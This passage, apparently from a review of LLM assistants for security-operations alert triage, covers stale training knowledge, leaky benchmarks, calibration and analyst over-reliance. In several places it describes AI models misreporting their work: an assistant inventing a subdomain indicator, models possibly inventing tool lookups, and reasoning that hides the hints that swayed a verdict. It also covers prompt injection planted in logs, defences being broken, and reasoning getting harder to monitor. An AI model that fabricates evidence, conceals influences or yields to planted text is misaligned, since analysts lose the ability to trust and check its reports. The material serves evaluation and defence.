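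A model's own training data is the hardest source to inspect. The model learned associations between names, addresses and attacks from text of many dates, and it generally can't determine when an association was true. It also has no information from after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model trained before March 2023 would associate 3CX only with phone software, which might lead it to underestimate the risk of the infected app. A later model may have learned about the attack and overestimate the risk of a harmless new version. In both cases the verdict could depend on information from training that doesn't appear in the trace.

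It is unclear how often this changes a triage verdict. In a related study, *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 turn raw attack data into threat intelligence. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the indicators and struggled to base every claim on the evidence supplied. The study suggests that giving a model current evidence is not enough to make it rely only on that evidence, though it doesn't establish that the unsupported claims came from old training data.

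Such errors can also spread between organizations. In a survey by Vasan and colleagues, three of the 18 practitioners already used language models to prepare intelligence for others. If a shared report includes a model's unsupported claim, another organization's assistant may later retrieve the claim and treat it as outside confirmation.

A SOC can rely less on what the model learned in training by giving it today's date and requiring it to cite a dated source for every claim about an indicator. Updating the model moves the training cutoff forward, but the new model still mixes old and new facts.

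### Why tests on old alerts can look too good

A SOC will probably test an assistant on past alerts first, since it knows how those cases ended. If the assistant can query live threat intelligence during the test, it will receive information that did not exist when the alerts fired. An assistant investigating the first 3CX alert, from March 22, 2023, would now find years of reports about the attack, so a correct verdict would be almost no evidence of what it would have recommended that day.

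Suppose a SOC tests an assistant on 100 old attack alerts, each involving a different address that a feed now lists as malicious. A lookup today would flag all 100. If the addresses followed the pattern Bouwman and colleagues found, about 81 would have been listed only after the activity was over, so a lookup at the time would have found nothing on those 81. The assistant might have caught some of those attacks from the logs, but a test that uses today's feed couldn't show how many.

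Some benchmarks provide threat intelligence without the delays and gaps of real feeds. *LEGION* (2026) tests how well agents investigate attacks hidden among ordinary activity, and its threat intelligence tools draw on the list of indicators from the simulated attacks. When an agent looks up a domain used in an attack, the tools therefore identify it as malicious. The benchmark can still measure whether an agent looks up the right things, but its scores probably overstate performance against a new attack.

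Later information helps determine what the right answer was. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) waited three to four years before using VirusTotal's verdicts, because the service can take months or years to flag a malicious file. *EMBER2024* checked its files again at least 90 days after their first submission. These delays make the labels more reliable, but it is a mistake to let the assistant see the later verdicts as evidence.

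A fair test would give the assistant only what was available when the alert arrived, which is possible if the SOC stored the original lookup results. If it didn't, it can run the assistant on new alerts without acting on the recommendations, then compare them with what analysts know a few months later. Using new alerts also ensures that the model didn't read about the incident in training, which stored lookups can't do. Testing old alerts with today's intelligence could occasionally make an assistant look worse, for example if an attacker's old address now belongs to a respectable company, but hindsight is likely to help it much more than it hurts.

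### Text written by attackers

Attackers write some of the evidence in an investigation, such as the wording of a phishing email, the names of malicious files and parts of the web requests recorded in server logs. A language model reads this text along with its instructions and has no completely reliable way to tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore plant text in a log that influences the model as if the SOC had written it, an attack known as prompt injection.

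The text can mislead a model without containing an instruction, for example by suggesting a harmless explanation for the activity. The model may accept it because real logs are full of such explanations. Even small changes in wording can matter, as Kisielewicz and colleagues found with altered web requests.

Researchers have measured several defenses against planted instructions, though mostly outside alert triage. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) marked outside text so that models could tell it apart from their instructions. This reduced the attacks' success rate from over 50% to under 2% on models that are now dated. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 defenses and broke most of them over 90% of the time. The designers of most of these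 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Marking outside text takes little effort and is worth doing, but a SOC shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who can keep trying.

Limiting what the assistant can do offers more dependable protection. A planted instruction can't make an assistant with read-only tools, such as the university's, delete a file or unblock an address. The instruction can still affect the verdict, though, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden may only need the alert to be closed. The attacker has a more direct way to achieve this if the assistant can close alerts by itself than if its recommendations go to an analyst.

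Attacker-written text is also a problem for AIDA because it treats a positive explanation as grounds for closing an alert, and an attacker may be able to supply one. Unlike a file name that mentions a backup, an entry in the SOC's own schedule is evidence of one, provided that the attacker can't edit the schedule. Shared intelligence calls for the same caution because, as Iklody and colleagues warn, someone could feed false information into a sharing community to harm its members. The assistant would then receive that information from a source that the SOC has told it to trust.

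## Can an analyst check the reasons the assistant gives?

An assistant's report gives reasons for its recommendation, and an analyst can check many of them without knowing how the model works. How much effort this takes depends on where each statement came from. Most reports mix four kinds of statement, often within one paragraph:

| Kind of statement | Example | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
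| Quoted tool result | "17 of 95 engines flagged the domain." | Find the same value in the tool's output. |
| Summary of a tool result | "The host's logs contain no matching process." | Read the query and the rows it returned, and look for anything the summary leaves out. |
| Inference from several results | "The device is likely compromised." | Confirm each fact, then ask whether a harmless explanation fits them equally well. |
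| Claim with no source | A domain that appears in neither the alert nor any tool result | Search the alert and all the tool results, then look for an outside source. |

Software can check a quoted result by searching the stored output for the same value. Checking a summary takes longer because a person has to judge what the model omitted. If a summary includes a search that found nothing, the analyst also needs to know which log and time window the search covered.

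An inference can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. Banstola and colleagues describe a ticket about a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless service that shows visitors their IP address. A signature flagged the traffic because infostealers (malware that steals passwords and other data) use such services too. As background, the alert linked to VirusTotal's page on one infostealer. The assistant looked up that infostealer's file hash and described the malware as if it were on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that no matching process had run there. The hash and the VirusTotal result were real, but nothing connected them to this computer.

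A claim with no source can still be true. For example, a model may have learned in training that port 443 normally carries encrypted traffic, and the analyst will know that too. But if a claim names a particular domain or piece of malware, the analyst has to find a source for it or leave it out of the case.

### An invented subdomain

The university's assistant once invented an indicator. The alert came from a signature that matches a tunneling service's domain pattern, and the assistant's draft flagged as suspicious a specific subdomain that fit the pattern. That subdomain was not in the alert or in any tool result, but it looked just like an indicator returned by a lookup. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking the assistant where the subdomain had come from.

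Banstola and colleagues contrast the invented subdomain with two invalid tool calls in the same 108 tickets. Both calls produced errors that anyone reading the transcript could see, whereas the invented subdomain produced none. The true number of fabrications may be higher than the one reported, because people had to notice a fabrication to count it.

A simple program could have caught the subdomain before the analyst saw the draft report. It would extract every domain, address and hash from the report, search for each one in the alert and the tool results, and flag any it could not find. It would have passed the infostealer's hash, which was in the alert, because it can detect invented evidence but not a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence.

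AIDA's Adversary does a more demanding version of this check by comparing each factual claim with the ledger. Because it is a language model, it can make mistakes that a text search would not. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how analysts use the ledger.

### Did the assistant run the lookup it describes?

A model can also invent an entire lookup, for example by writing that VirusTotal found a file clean when the model never queried VirusTotal. *Benchmarking the Agentic SOC*, which Elastic published in August 2026, describes a test for this failure. Elastic sells the product in which the models run, so it benefits if buyers believe it tests them carefully, but most of the test's design is sensible.

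The test simulates an intrusion in which a legitimate-looking program, BluetoothService.exe, loads a malicious file. Every model uses the same agent, tools and data, and receives 21 requests, three for each of seven tasks, such as alert analysis, threat hunting and writing detection rules. The three requests for each task are progressively less explicit. In alert analysis, the most explicit request attaches an alert and asks what to do about it, while the vaguest mentions "noise" on a server and asks whether it is a real threat or a false positive. A full run with more than two dozen models produces over 500 conversations.

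Elastic's software records every tool call, with its parameters and result. It then replaces the models' names with letters so that the judge, either a person or another model, does not know which model gave which answer. The judge scores both the answer and the choice of tools from 1 to 10. If the model didn't make a tool call that the task required, the score can be at most 6, however plausible the answer.

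Elastic's results from November 2026 cover 55 models. Of these, 51 scored 9 or 10 on requests for a specific action, such as a hash lookup. Many did worse on alert analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 9, but 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra with a 4, scored 5 or below, which Elastic classes as "not recommended".

The scores suggest that most current models run a lookup when asked to. Elastic doesn't report how often models invent results, and the scores can't be used to work this out because each one also reflects the quality of the answer. The test is small, and all its agent requests concern one real attack, so a model that called everything malicious would always reach the right verdict.

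Elastic represents the malicious file with the hash of the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect by design, so that VirusTotal returns a "malicious" verdict on every run. This creates another problem, because the hash is widely known. A model might recognize it from training and could lose points for correctly calling the file a harmless test. This might account for some of the low scores in alert analysis.

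### A sound argument may not be the model's real reason

Suppose an assistant closes an alert about a large nighttime transfer and writes that the transfer matches the backup schedule. The analyst confirms the schedule, the account and the destination, so the stated reason justifies closing the alert. But the assistant may have closed it because a colleague had written "probably fine" in the ticket. If so, it might also close an alert about a real attack when the ticket contains a similar note, and give an equally convincing reason.

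Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the prompt should affect the answer only through the written steps. An unfaithful model can go directly from the prompt to the answer without using its written steps, even though they may look complete.

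To test for such shortcuts, researchers add a misleading hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

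The acknowledgment rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was a claim that the model had given a particular answer before. It was also fairly low (53.9%) when the hint was an expert's opinion. Colleagues' comments and the outcomes of past alerts give a triage assistant similar cues.

The models mentioned the hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A triage report corresponds to the final answer, so an analyst who reads only the report may miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

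These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young classified the same responses in another way, the overall rate was 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main method gave 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues measured 39% in 2025, probably in part because their hints were less explicit. They measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these tests involved security alerts or the strongest current models. They are good evidence that a model can leave out what influenced it, but a SOC can't use them to estimate how often its own assistant does so.

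Even a model's complete reasoning doesn't reliably show which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then restarted the model 50 times from each step to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two similar steps suggested that there might be an error somewhere. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but still missed much of what mattered.

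Much of the reasoning also came after the outcome was fairly predictable. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with thinking mode on, a correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onward. If the same happens in triage, an assistant may often reach a verdict early and then write several paragraphs that have little effect on it.

### What providers show of the reasoning

Analysts often cannot read the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return a model's reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, while OpenAI returns only summaries for its o-series and GPT-5.5 models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) say some reasons for withholding it are legitimate, because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

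Summarizing the model's reasoning adds another step at which information can be lost. If the full reasoning mentioned a colleague's note and the summary doesn't, the analyst has no way to notice the omission. A SOC that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware can keep the full reasoning.

The full reasoning text may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. The model that investigates best may therefore not be the one whose reasoning is most useful for a SOC to read.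 Most of the evidence comes from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

### What a confidence score is worth

Many assistants attach a confidence score to each verdict, and some products use it to decide whether to close an alert. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right. Of all verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the formula for a common measure, the expected calibration error:

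expected calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Researchers group the verdicts by confidence. For each group, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always states a confidence of 1.0 but is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8.

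A calibrated confidence score can still mislead a SOC that closes alerts scoring above a threshold. If 50 of 10,000 alerts come from attacks, the average alert has a 0.5% chance of coming from one. An alert that the assistant calls benign with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 has a 5% chance, ten times the average. If the SOC closed 100 such alerts, it would dismiss about five that came from attacks.

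A model can also be well calibrated overall and still make errors that follow a pattern. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that states 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who knew the pattern could predict the mistakes. In a SOC, the errors might all come from one detection rule, so it makes sense to check calibration separately for each rule.

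Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave scores that consistently exceeded the agents' success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking, so a SOC could use such scores to decide which cases to review first without treating 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a similar problem with the scores that detection systems show analysts and recommends correcting them against known outcomes.

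Measurements for triage itself are scarce. In Canale's simulation, a small Gemini model wrongly closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. When a policy let it close only alerts where it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9, it still closed 17 of them. Every event it cited was real, so a check for invented evidence would have caught none of these errors.

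Canale also trained a small open model for triage, but it output a confidence of 0.9 on every alert because every example in its training data had that number, so a threshold of 0.9 had no effect. Canale suggests computing confidence separately from the model's written answer, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this. CrowdStrike's separate confidence model, described earlier, takes this approach, but its threshold did not perform as expected on new alerts.

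In AIDA, the Adversary scores the strength of its own objection. The score was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the Judge overruled the Strategist, and at most 0.2 in the other 1,216. All 19 of AIDA's wrong final verdicts, including the seven missed attacks, were among those 1,216, so an analyst who reviewed only the 31 overruled cases would have found none of the errors.

### Is shorter reasoning easier to audit?

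Long reasoning takes time to read, and some researchers have tried to shorten it without losing the important parts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AIDR, which supports each verdict with three to five bullet points.

To create the training data, the researchers first have a language model write a long explanation for each labeled alert, usually in 10 to 15 steps. Software then estimates each step's relevance from a gradient, which measures how strongly the probability of the correct label responds to small changes in that step. The software keeps the steps with the most relevance per token, and the researchers train other models to write these condensed explanations along with their verdicts.

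AIDR, which writes shorter reasoning, assigned the correct risk level to 94.2% of alerts, compared with 90.1% for a model that wrote long reasoning, and took 2.31 seconds per alert instead of 3.89. But the shorter reasoning may not be why AIDR was more accurate. AIDR also uses specialized models for different types of threat, and when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a single model, accuracy fell to 88.5%, below that of the long-reasoning model. They also report the reduction in tokens as 68% in some places and 29% in others, but their measured results support 29%.

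The evidence that AIDR's output is auditable is weaker still, because Zhao and colleagues did not test whether analysts could find errors in it. The gradients come from the model that helped build the training data, not the model that judges alerts, so the bullet points don't establish why the judging model reached a particular verdict. Shortening could also remove the information an auditor most needs, such as evidence against the verdict or a search that found nothing.

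Five short claims are still quicker to check than 15, if each can be traced to a log entry. AIDR's output has fields for the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence, but none for the evidence behind each bullet point. Adding an evidence field would probably help an auditor more than using gradients to choose the bullet points.

### Checks that don't depend on the model's account

An analyst can check whether the evidence supports a recommendation without knowing what caused the model to produce it. The source system's record is a better basis for this check than the model's description of that record, which is why the university's tools began to attach screenshots of lookup pages. Looking at the evidence before reading the explanation also helps, since a fluent explanation can persuade even when it is wrong.

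The most useful way for an analyst to check an inference is to look for evidence that should exist if the inference is true. If an infostealer ran on the Windows computer, the logs should contain its process. If a transfer at night was a backup, the backup server should have received it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

A SOC can also test what influences its assistant without relying on the assistant's stated reasons. If analysts suspect that ticket comments affect the verdicts, they can run the same alerts with and without the comments, several times each because results vary between runs. A consistent difference shows that the comments affect the verdicts, even if the stated reasons never include them.

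Checking the evidence in a report does not reveal evidence that the assistant never collected, so before closing an alert, the analyst also has to consider which relevant logs the assistant did not search. Banstola and colleagues point out that the assistant saves no time if checking its work takes longer than investigating by hand. Software can match the addresses, hashes and counts to their sources, which leaves the analyst more time to judge the inferences and look for missing evidence.

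## What do analysts do with the recommendations?

Few researchers have measured whether recommendations affect what analysts do. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey had evidence from working SOCs. The most detailed evidence so far comes from the September 2026 study by Banstola and colleagues, who compared drafts from the University of South Florida's assistant with the reports that analysts filed.

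During 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts in the university's SOC and built the assistant around that work. Only in the last four months could their colleagues choose to use it, if the SOC's managers considered them experienced enough. The analysis covers 108 tickets from April 29 to July 31, 2026, and excludes the researchers' own. Six analysts handled these tickets, but three of them handled 100 of the 108. The assistant mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on the SOC's own hardware, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

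### Comparing the drafts with the filed reports

Analysts in this SOC write and attach a report to close each ticket. Two researchers compared each report with the transcript of the assistant's investigation and recorded what had happened to the text, screenshots, verdict and recommended action in the assistant's draft. They developed their categories on 30 tickets, then coded the other 78 independently and agreed on over 99% of the coding decisions.

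Software also scored the similarity of each draft and report from 0 to 100%. It used the token set ratio, which ignores word order and gives 100% whenever one text contains all the distinct words of the other. A report could therefore score 100% even if the analyst had deleted half of the draft, or had kept all of it and added several paragraphs. A high score means only that the analyst replaced little of the wording. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they mentioned the same addresses, machines and signatures as the draft.

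The median score was 96.7%. Scores were at least 95% on 59 tickets, below 75% on 28 and in between on only 21. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly either took a draft nearly whole or discarded it. The split is less clear in their own coding, in which analysts used the text essentially word for word on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on 10. Of the 28 tickets that scored below 75%, 21 still contained some of the draft.

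### Analysts kept the text more often than the judgment

Analysts used some or all of the draft text in the filed report on 91% of tickets, but they kept the verdict on only 67% and the recommended action on 69%. When they used part of a draft, they most often pasted in nearly all of it and changed only the recommendation (20 tickets).

The published counts imply the following verdicts:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Total |
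|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts accepted every benign verdict but only 34 of the other 70. They made 34 of the 36 verdicts they changed less severe.

The 69% for recommended actions includes 38 tickets on which the assistant called the alert benign and recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and replaced it with no action 34 times. They never added an action that the assistant had not proposed.

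Analysts made some of these changes because the recommended action was no longer needed. On two tickets, they agreed that the activity was malicious but deleted the recommendation because someone had already disabled the user's account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

In the seven outright conflicts, the assistant labeled the alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. The assistant was clearly wrong about one, the infostealer ticket, but either label was reasonable for the other six. In four of those six, incoming traffic matched a signature for malware communication but came from a large cloud provider's address with a clean reputation. The analysts filed these alerts as benign because the firewall had blocked the traffic. A SOC that counts failed attacks as true positives might have labeled them malicious, as the assistant did.

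### Agreement is not correctness

No one independently established which of the 108 alerts came from attacks, so the study can't show who was right when the analysts and the assistant disagreed. Their agreement doesn't show that the assistant was right either, because the analysts saw its work before they filed their own verdicts and it may have persuaded them.

This matters most for the 38 alerts that both the assistant and the analyst called benign. If one of them came from a real attack, the study would count the missed attack as an agreement.

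Analysts changed verdicts and caught several mistakes, and Banstola and colleagues say this seems to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The changes are good evidence that analysts read the drafts, but weak evidence that they would challenge an assistant that wrongly recommended closing an alert, because almost all of the changes made the outcome less severe. A better test would be to have other analysts investigate some of the same tickets without seeing the drafts, and Banstola and colleagues suggest something similar as a next step.

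The percentages may not apply to other tickets, even in the same SOC. Analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. They also used an unofficial tool at their own risk, which probably made them more careful than they would be with a product management had approved. The researchers who built the assistant worked alongside the analysts and kept improving it, so the 108 tickets don't all test the same system.

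### Deleting the assistant's uncertainty

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain and filed the alert as benign. These are probably the same 26 listed in the table as uncertain verdicts closed as benign. Fifteen of them were the Cloudflare tunnel alerts, which analysts had good reason to think harmless on a campus network.

Deleting the assistant's statement of uncertainty can be reasonable when the analyst has information that the assistant lacked, but it becomes a problem if the analyst doesn't record that information. Someone who later reads only the filed report will see a confident verdict and evidence that the assistant treated as inconclusive. Analysts added substantial text of their own to only 26 of the 108 reports, and the paper doesn't state how many of these additions explained why an uncertain alert was harmless.

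A better edit would keep the uncertainty and add the reason for closing. For example, the analyst could write in the report that it was unclear from the logs who had set up the tunnel, but that the device was registered to a student and such tunnels were common. This takes one more sentence and lets a later reader check the assumption.

### Few follow-up questions

Analysts could question the assistant, give it more information or ask it to search further, but they sent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. The most common requests were for raw evidence (six tickets) and for a different format or length (five). On four tickets, the analyst pointed out a step the assistant had missed. One analyst asked the assistant for a joke, and another told it what to recommend.

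Analysts discarded the draft text on four of these 17 tickets, compared with six of the other 91. Analysts were more likely to send a message when something was already wrong, and the conversation didn't always fix it, so the messages probably didn't make the drafts worse.

Analysts asked the assistant to explain its method or source on only one ticket. That was probably the question that exposed the invented subdomain, which suggests that such questions are worth asking more often. The interface displayed every tool call and its raw result, so analysts could also check a claim without typing anything, and the lack of messages doesn't prove that they skipped their checks. The published results don't include how often they checked this way.

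### Why screenshots may have increased use

The assistant's early drafts presented lookup results only as text. The text was accurate, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. From May 28, 2026, the assistant's software also opened the web page for each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft.

A screenshot of a lookup result is easier to trust than the same result in text, because this text-only model could have made up the text but not the image. Banstola and colleagues conclude that whether analysts adopt an assistant depends on how quickly they can verify its output, as well as on how accurate it is.

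Convenience could also explain the change. Analysts in this SOC always put screenshots in their reports, so with a text-only draft they still had to revisit each page. After May 28, they reused all the assistant's screenshots on 78 of 105 tickets and some on another 17. They also added at least one image of their own on 51 of the 108 tickets, so the assistant often didn't supply everything they wanted to show.

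The median similarity score rose from 50.0% before the change to 96.7% after it, but only three tickets came before the change, and one of them already scored at least 95%. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive. The growth in use is somewhat better evidence. Analysts ran almost none of the SOC's tickets through the assistant in its first four weeks, and nearly half in the last four weeks measured. But there was no comparison group, the analysts were gaining experience with the assistant at the same time, and in July the researchers added new default instructions with a different report layout.

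A screenshot shows what a page displayed, but not whether the assistant looked up the right thing or drew the right conclusion. On the infostealer ticket, for example, a genuine VirusTotal page would not have made the assistant's conclusion correct.

#### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

Analysts could write their own instructions for the assistant, including the order in which it searched and how it laid out its reports. The median similarity score was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where they used their own instructions and 69.8% on the 38 where they used the original default. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts who shape an assistant become more comfortable trusting it.

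The scores don't establish that, because the researchers' revised default changed only the layout of the report, and the 15 tickets that used it still had a median score of 94.2%. Analysts may have rewritten less when the draft already looked like a report they would file. Those who wrote their own instructions may also have been more enthusiastic about the assistant to begin with.

### Does the assistant save time?

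Banstola and colleagues measured the time from loading a ticket into the assistant to closing it. They had no such record for tickets that analysts handled by hand, so they asked the analysts for estimates. The table shows the three analysts with enough tickets to compare:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate for working by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
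|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one | 10 minutes per ticket |

From this, Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50%. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working, and the true saving could be larger. But people are often poor at estimating how long their work takes, and the analysts may have chosen easier tickets for the assistant. A5's times are consistent with a saving only if most of the tickets A5 handled with the assistant were complex. If they were routine, the assistant may have slowed A5 down.

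Toward the end of the study, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the assistant's name). This is strong evidence that A2 found the assistant useful. It also means the SOC would need to make sure A2 could still investigate alerts when the assistant was unavailable or wrong.

#### The eight-ticket trial

A small trial published in February 2026 gives a more direct comparison, although its participants had built the assistant themselves. Banstola and colleagues investigated eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. They were faster with the assistant on seven tickets and report an average time saving of about 40%.

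The published times give a slightly lower figure. The eight investigations took 105 minutes by hand and 68 minutes with the assistant, a saving of 36%. The average percentage saving per ticket was 30%, or 40% without the one ticket that took longer with the assistant.

Anyone who investigates a ticket for the second time already knows much of the answer, so the researchers worked by hand first on four tickets and used the assistant first on the other four. The average times in minutes and seconds show how much this mattered:

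| Method | When used first | When used second |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15:54 | 10:24 |
| With the assistant | 9:59 | 6:56 |

Investigations with the assistant were therefore about a third faster, whether they came first or second. But on the four tickets where the assistant was used first, they took only 4% less time than the later investigations by hand.

The slower ticket took 14:47 with the assistant and 10:21 by hand. A researcher had to decode part of the network traffic manually, which was quicker the second time. Banstola and colleagues argue that the order of the investigations, not the assistant, caused the delay. That is plausible, but the order would also have made the assistant look better on the four tickets they investigated by hand first. The trial is reasonable evidence that the assistant can save its designers time on routine work, but with so few tickets, the exact percentage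 means little. The paper also gives no error rate for either method, so the faster investigations may have been less accurate.

### What analysts ask a chat assistant

The largest record of SOC analysts' own questions comes from the security company eSentire. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Unlike the university's assistant, this model could not search the SOC's systems or the internet. Analysts opened it in a browser and pasted in any non-confidential material they wanted to ask about.

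In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a command found during an investigation would do. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% of the queries concerned code and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

Singh and colleagues interpret the 4% as a sign that analysts want help understanding the evidence but prefer to make the decision themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked with eSentire on the study, describes the result the same way. But the analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict from a model that couldn't see the logs, so the result is weak evidence about what they would want from an assistant that had already investigated the alert.

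The model could also influence a verdict when the analyst hadn't asked for one. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often pointed out suspicious behavior, and many answers described risks or recommended next steps. Singh and colleagues did not systematically analyze the answers or measure whether they were correct, so they could not determine how often the model changed an analyst's mind.

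Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to over 30 in early 2024, but varied widely among analysts. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. Thirteen stopped using it within two months, mostly without signs of frustration. One of them stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Other analysts kept using it for months despite apparent errors. CSIRO plans a longer study using two years of data, and will ask analysts about their experiences.

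More recent evidence also suggests that practitioners mostly use language models as aids. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. The posts mostly described models that supported a person's decisions. Fewer described triage systems with a person in the loop, and full autonomy was rare. The researchers could not verify that the people posting worked in security, and autonomous products have spread since.

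Many SOCs have not decided how analysts should use these tools. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a summary of research by the training organization SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### How a company's analysts came to use a new tool

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of language-model tools in a multinational company's SOC. Two doctoral students worked remotely in the SOC for six months in 2025 and built the tools with its staff. The study had 18 participants, including managers and members of related security teams. Two of the researchers also worked on the Florida field study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

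One of the tools wrote log searches for analysts. Its first version had learned mainly from examples on a vendor's website and had no separate place to enter an alert's details, so its searches contained generic or invented values. Analysts found that it disrupted their work. The researchers then added a box for log data, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute searches from their own investigations. Analysts used the tool more after these changes, though Hahn and colleagues do not report how often.

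Another tool drafted explanations of how an incident had happened. Its instructions required it to reuse details from the incident data and to state when information was missing. Analysts tried it on real incidents over several rounds and found its suggestions more relevant by the second demonstration.

Drawing on interviews and observation, Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' output as a hypothesis. Before relying on it, analysts considered whether they could check it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. The researchers did not test whether the checks caught errors.

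One new recruit who used the incident tool regularly said, "I start my investigation with this to get an approach for the investigation," and thought it could help train other newcomers. It might, but someone who has rarely investigated an incident alone is less likely to notice when the tool suggests the wrong approach. For that reason, the Florida SOC gave its assistant only to experienced analysts.

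## Does human review catch the assistant's mistakes?

SOC practitioners doubt that human review will always catch the assistant's mistakes. Thurner and colleagues asked 25 interviewees from 17 organizations to rate five risks of using language models: invented information, bias, performance that degrades over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's output without checking it as much as its error rate warrants. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

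The interviewees blamed over-reliance mostly on people, not the technology. They said that inexperienced analysts trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do, and that constant use weakens anyone's ability to check independently. Exhausted or rushed analysts accept an answer as a shortcut. A wrong answer may also come with a coherent explanation, and analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

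A SOC manager predicted that people who find the model works well might one day skip the review because that is easier. "And then they skip it again and again," the manager said, until the model is in effect making the decisions without anyone having noticed the change. A few interviewees admitted that they already don't always check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the prediction some support, since it says that people's early experiences with an automated system strongly shape how they use it later. If an assistant does well in its first month, analysts could therefore stop checking its recommendations.

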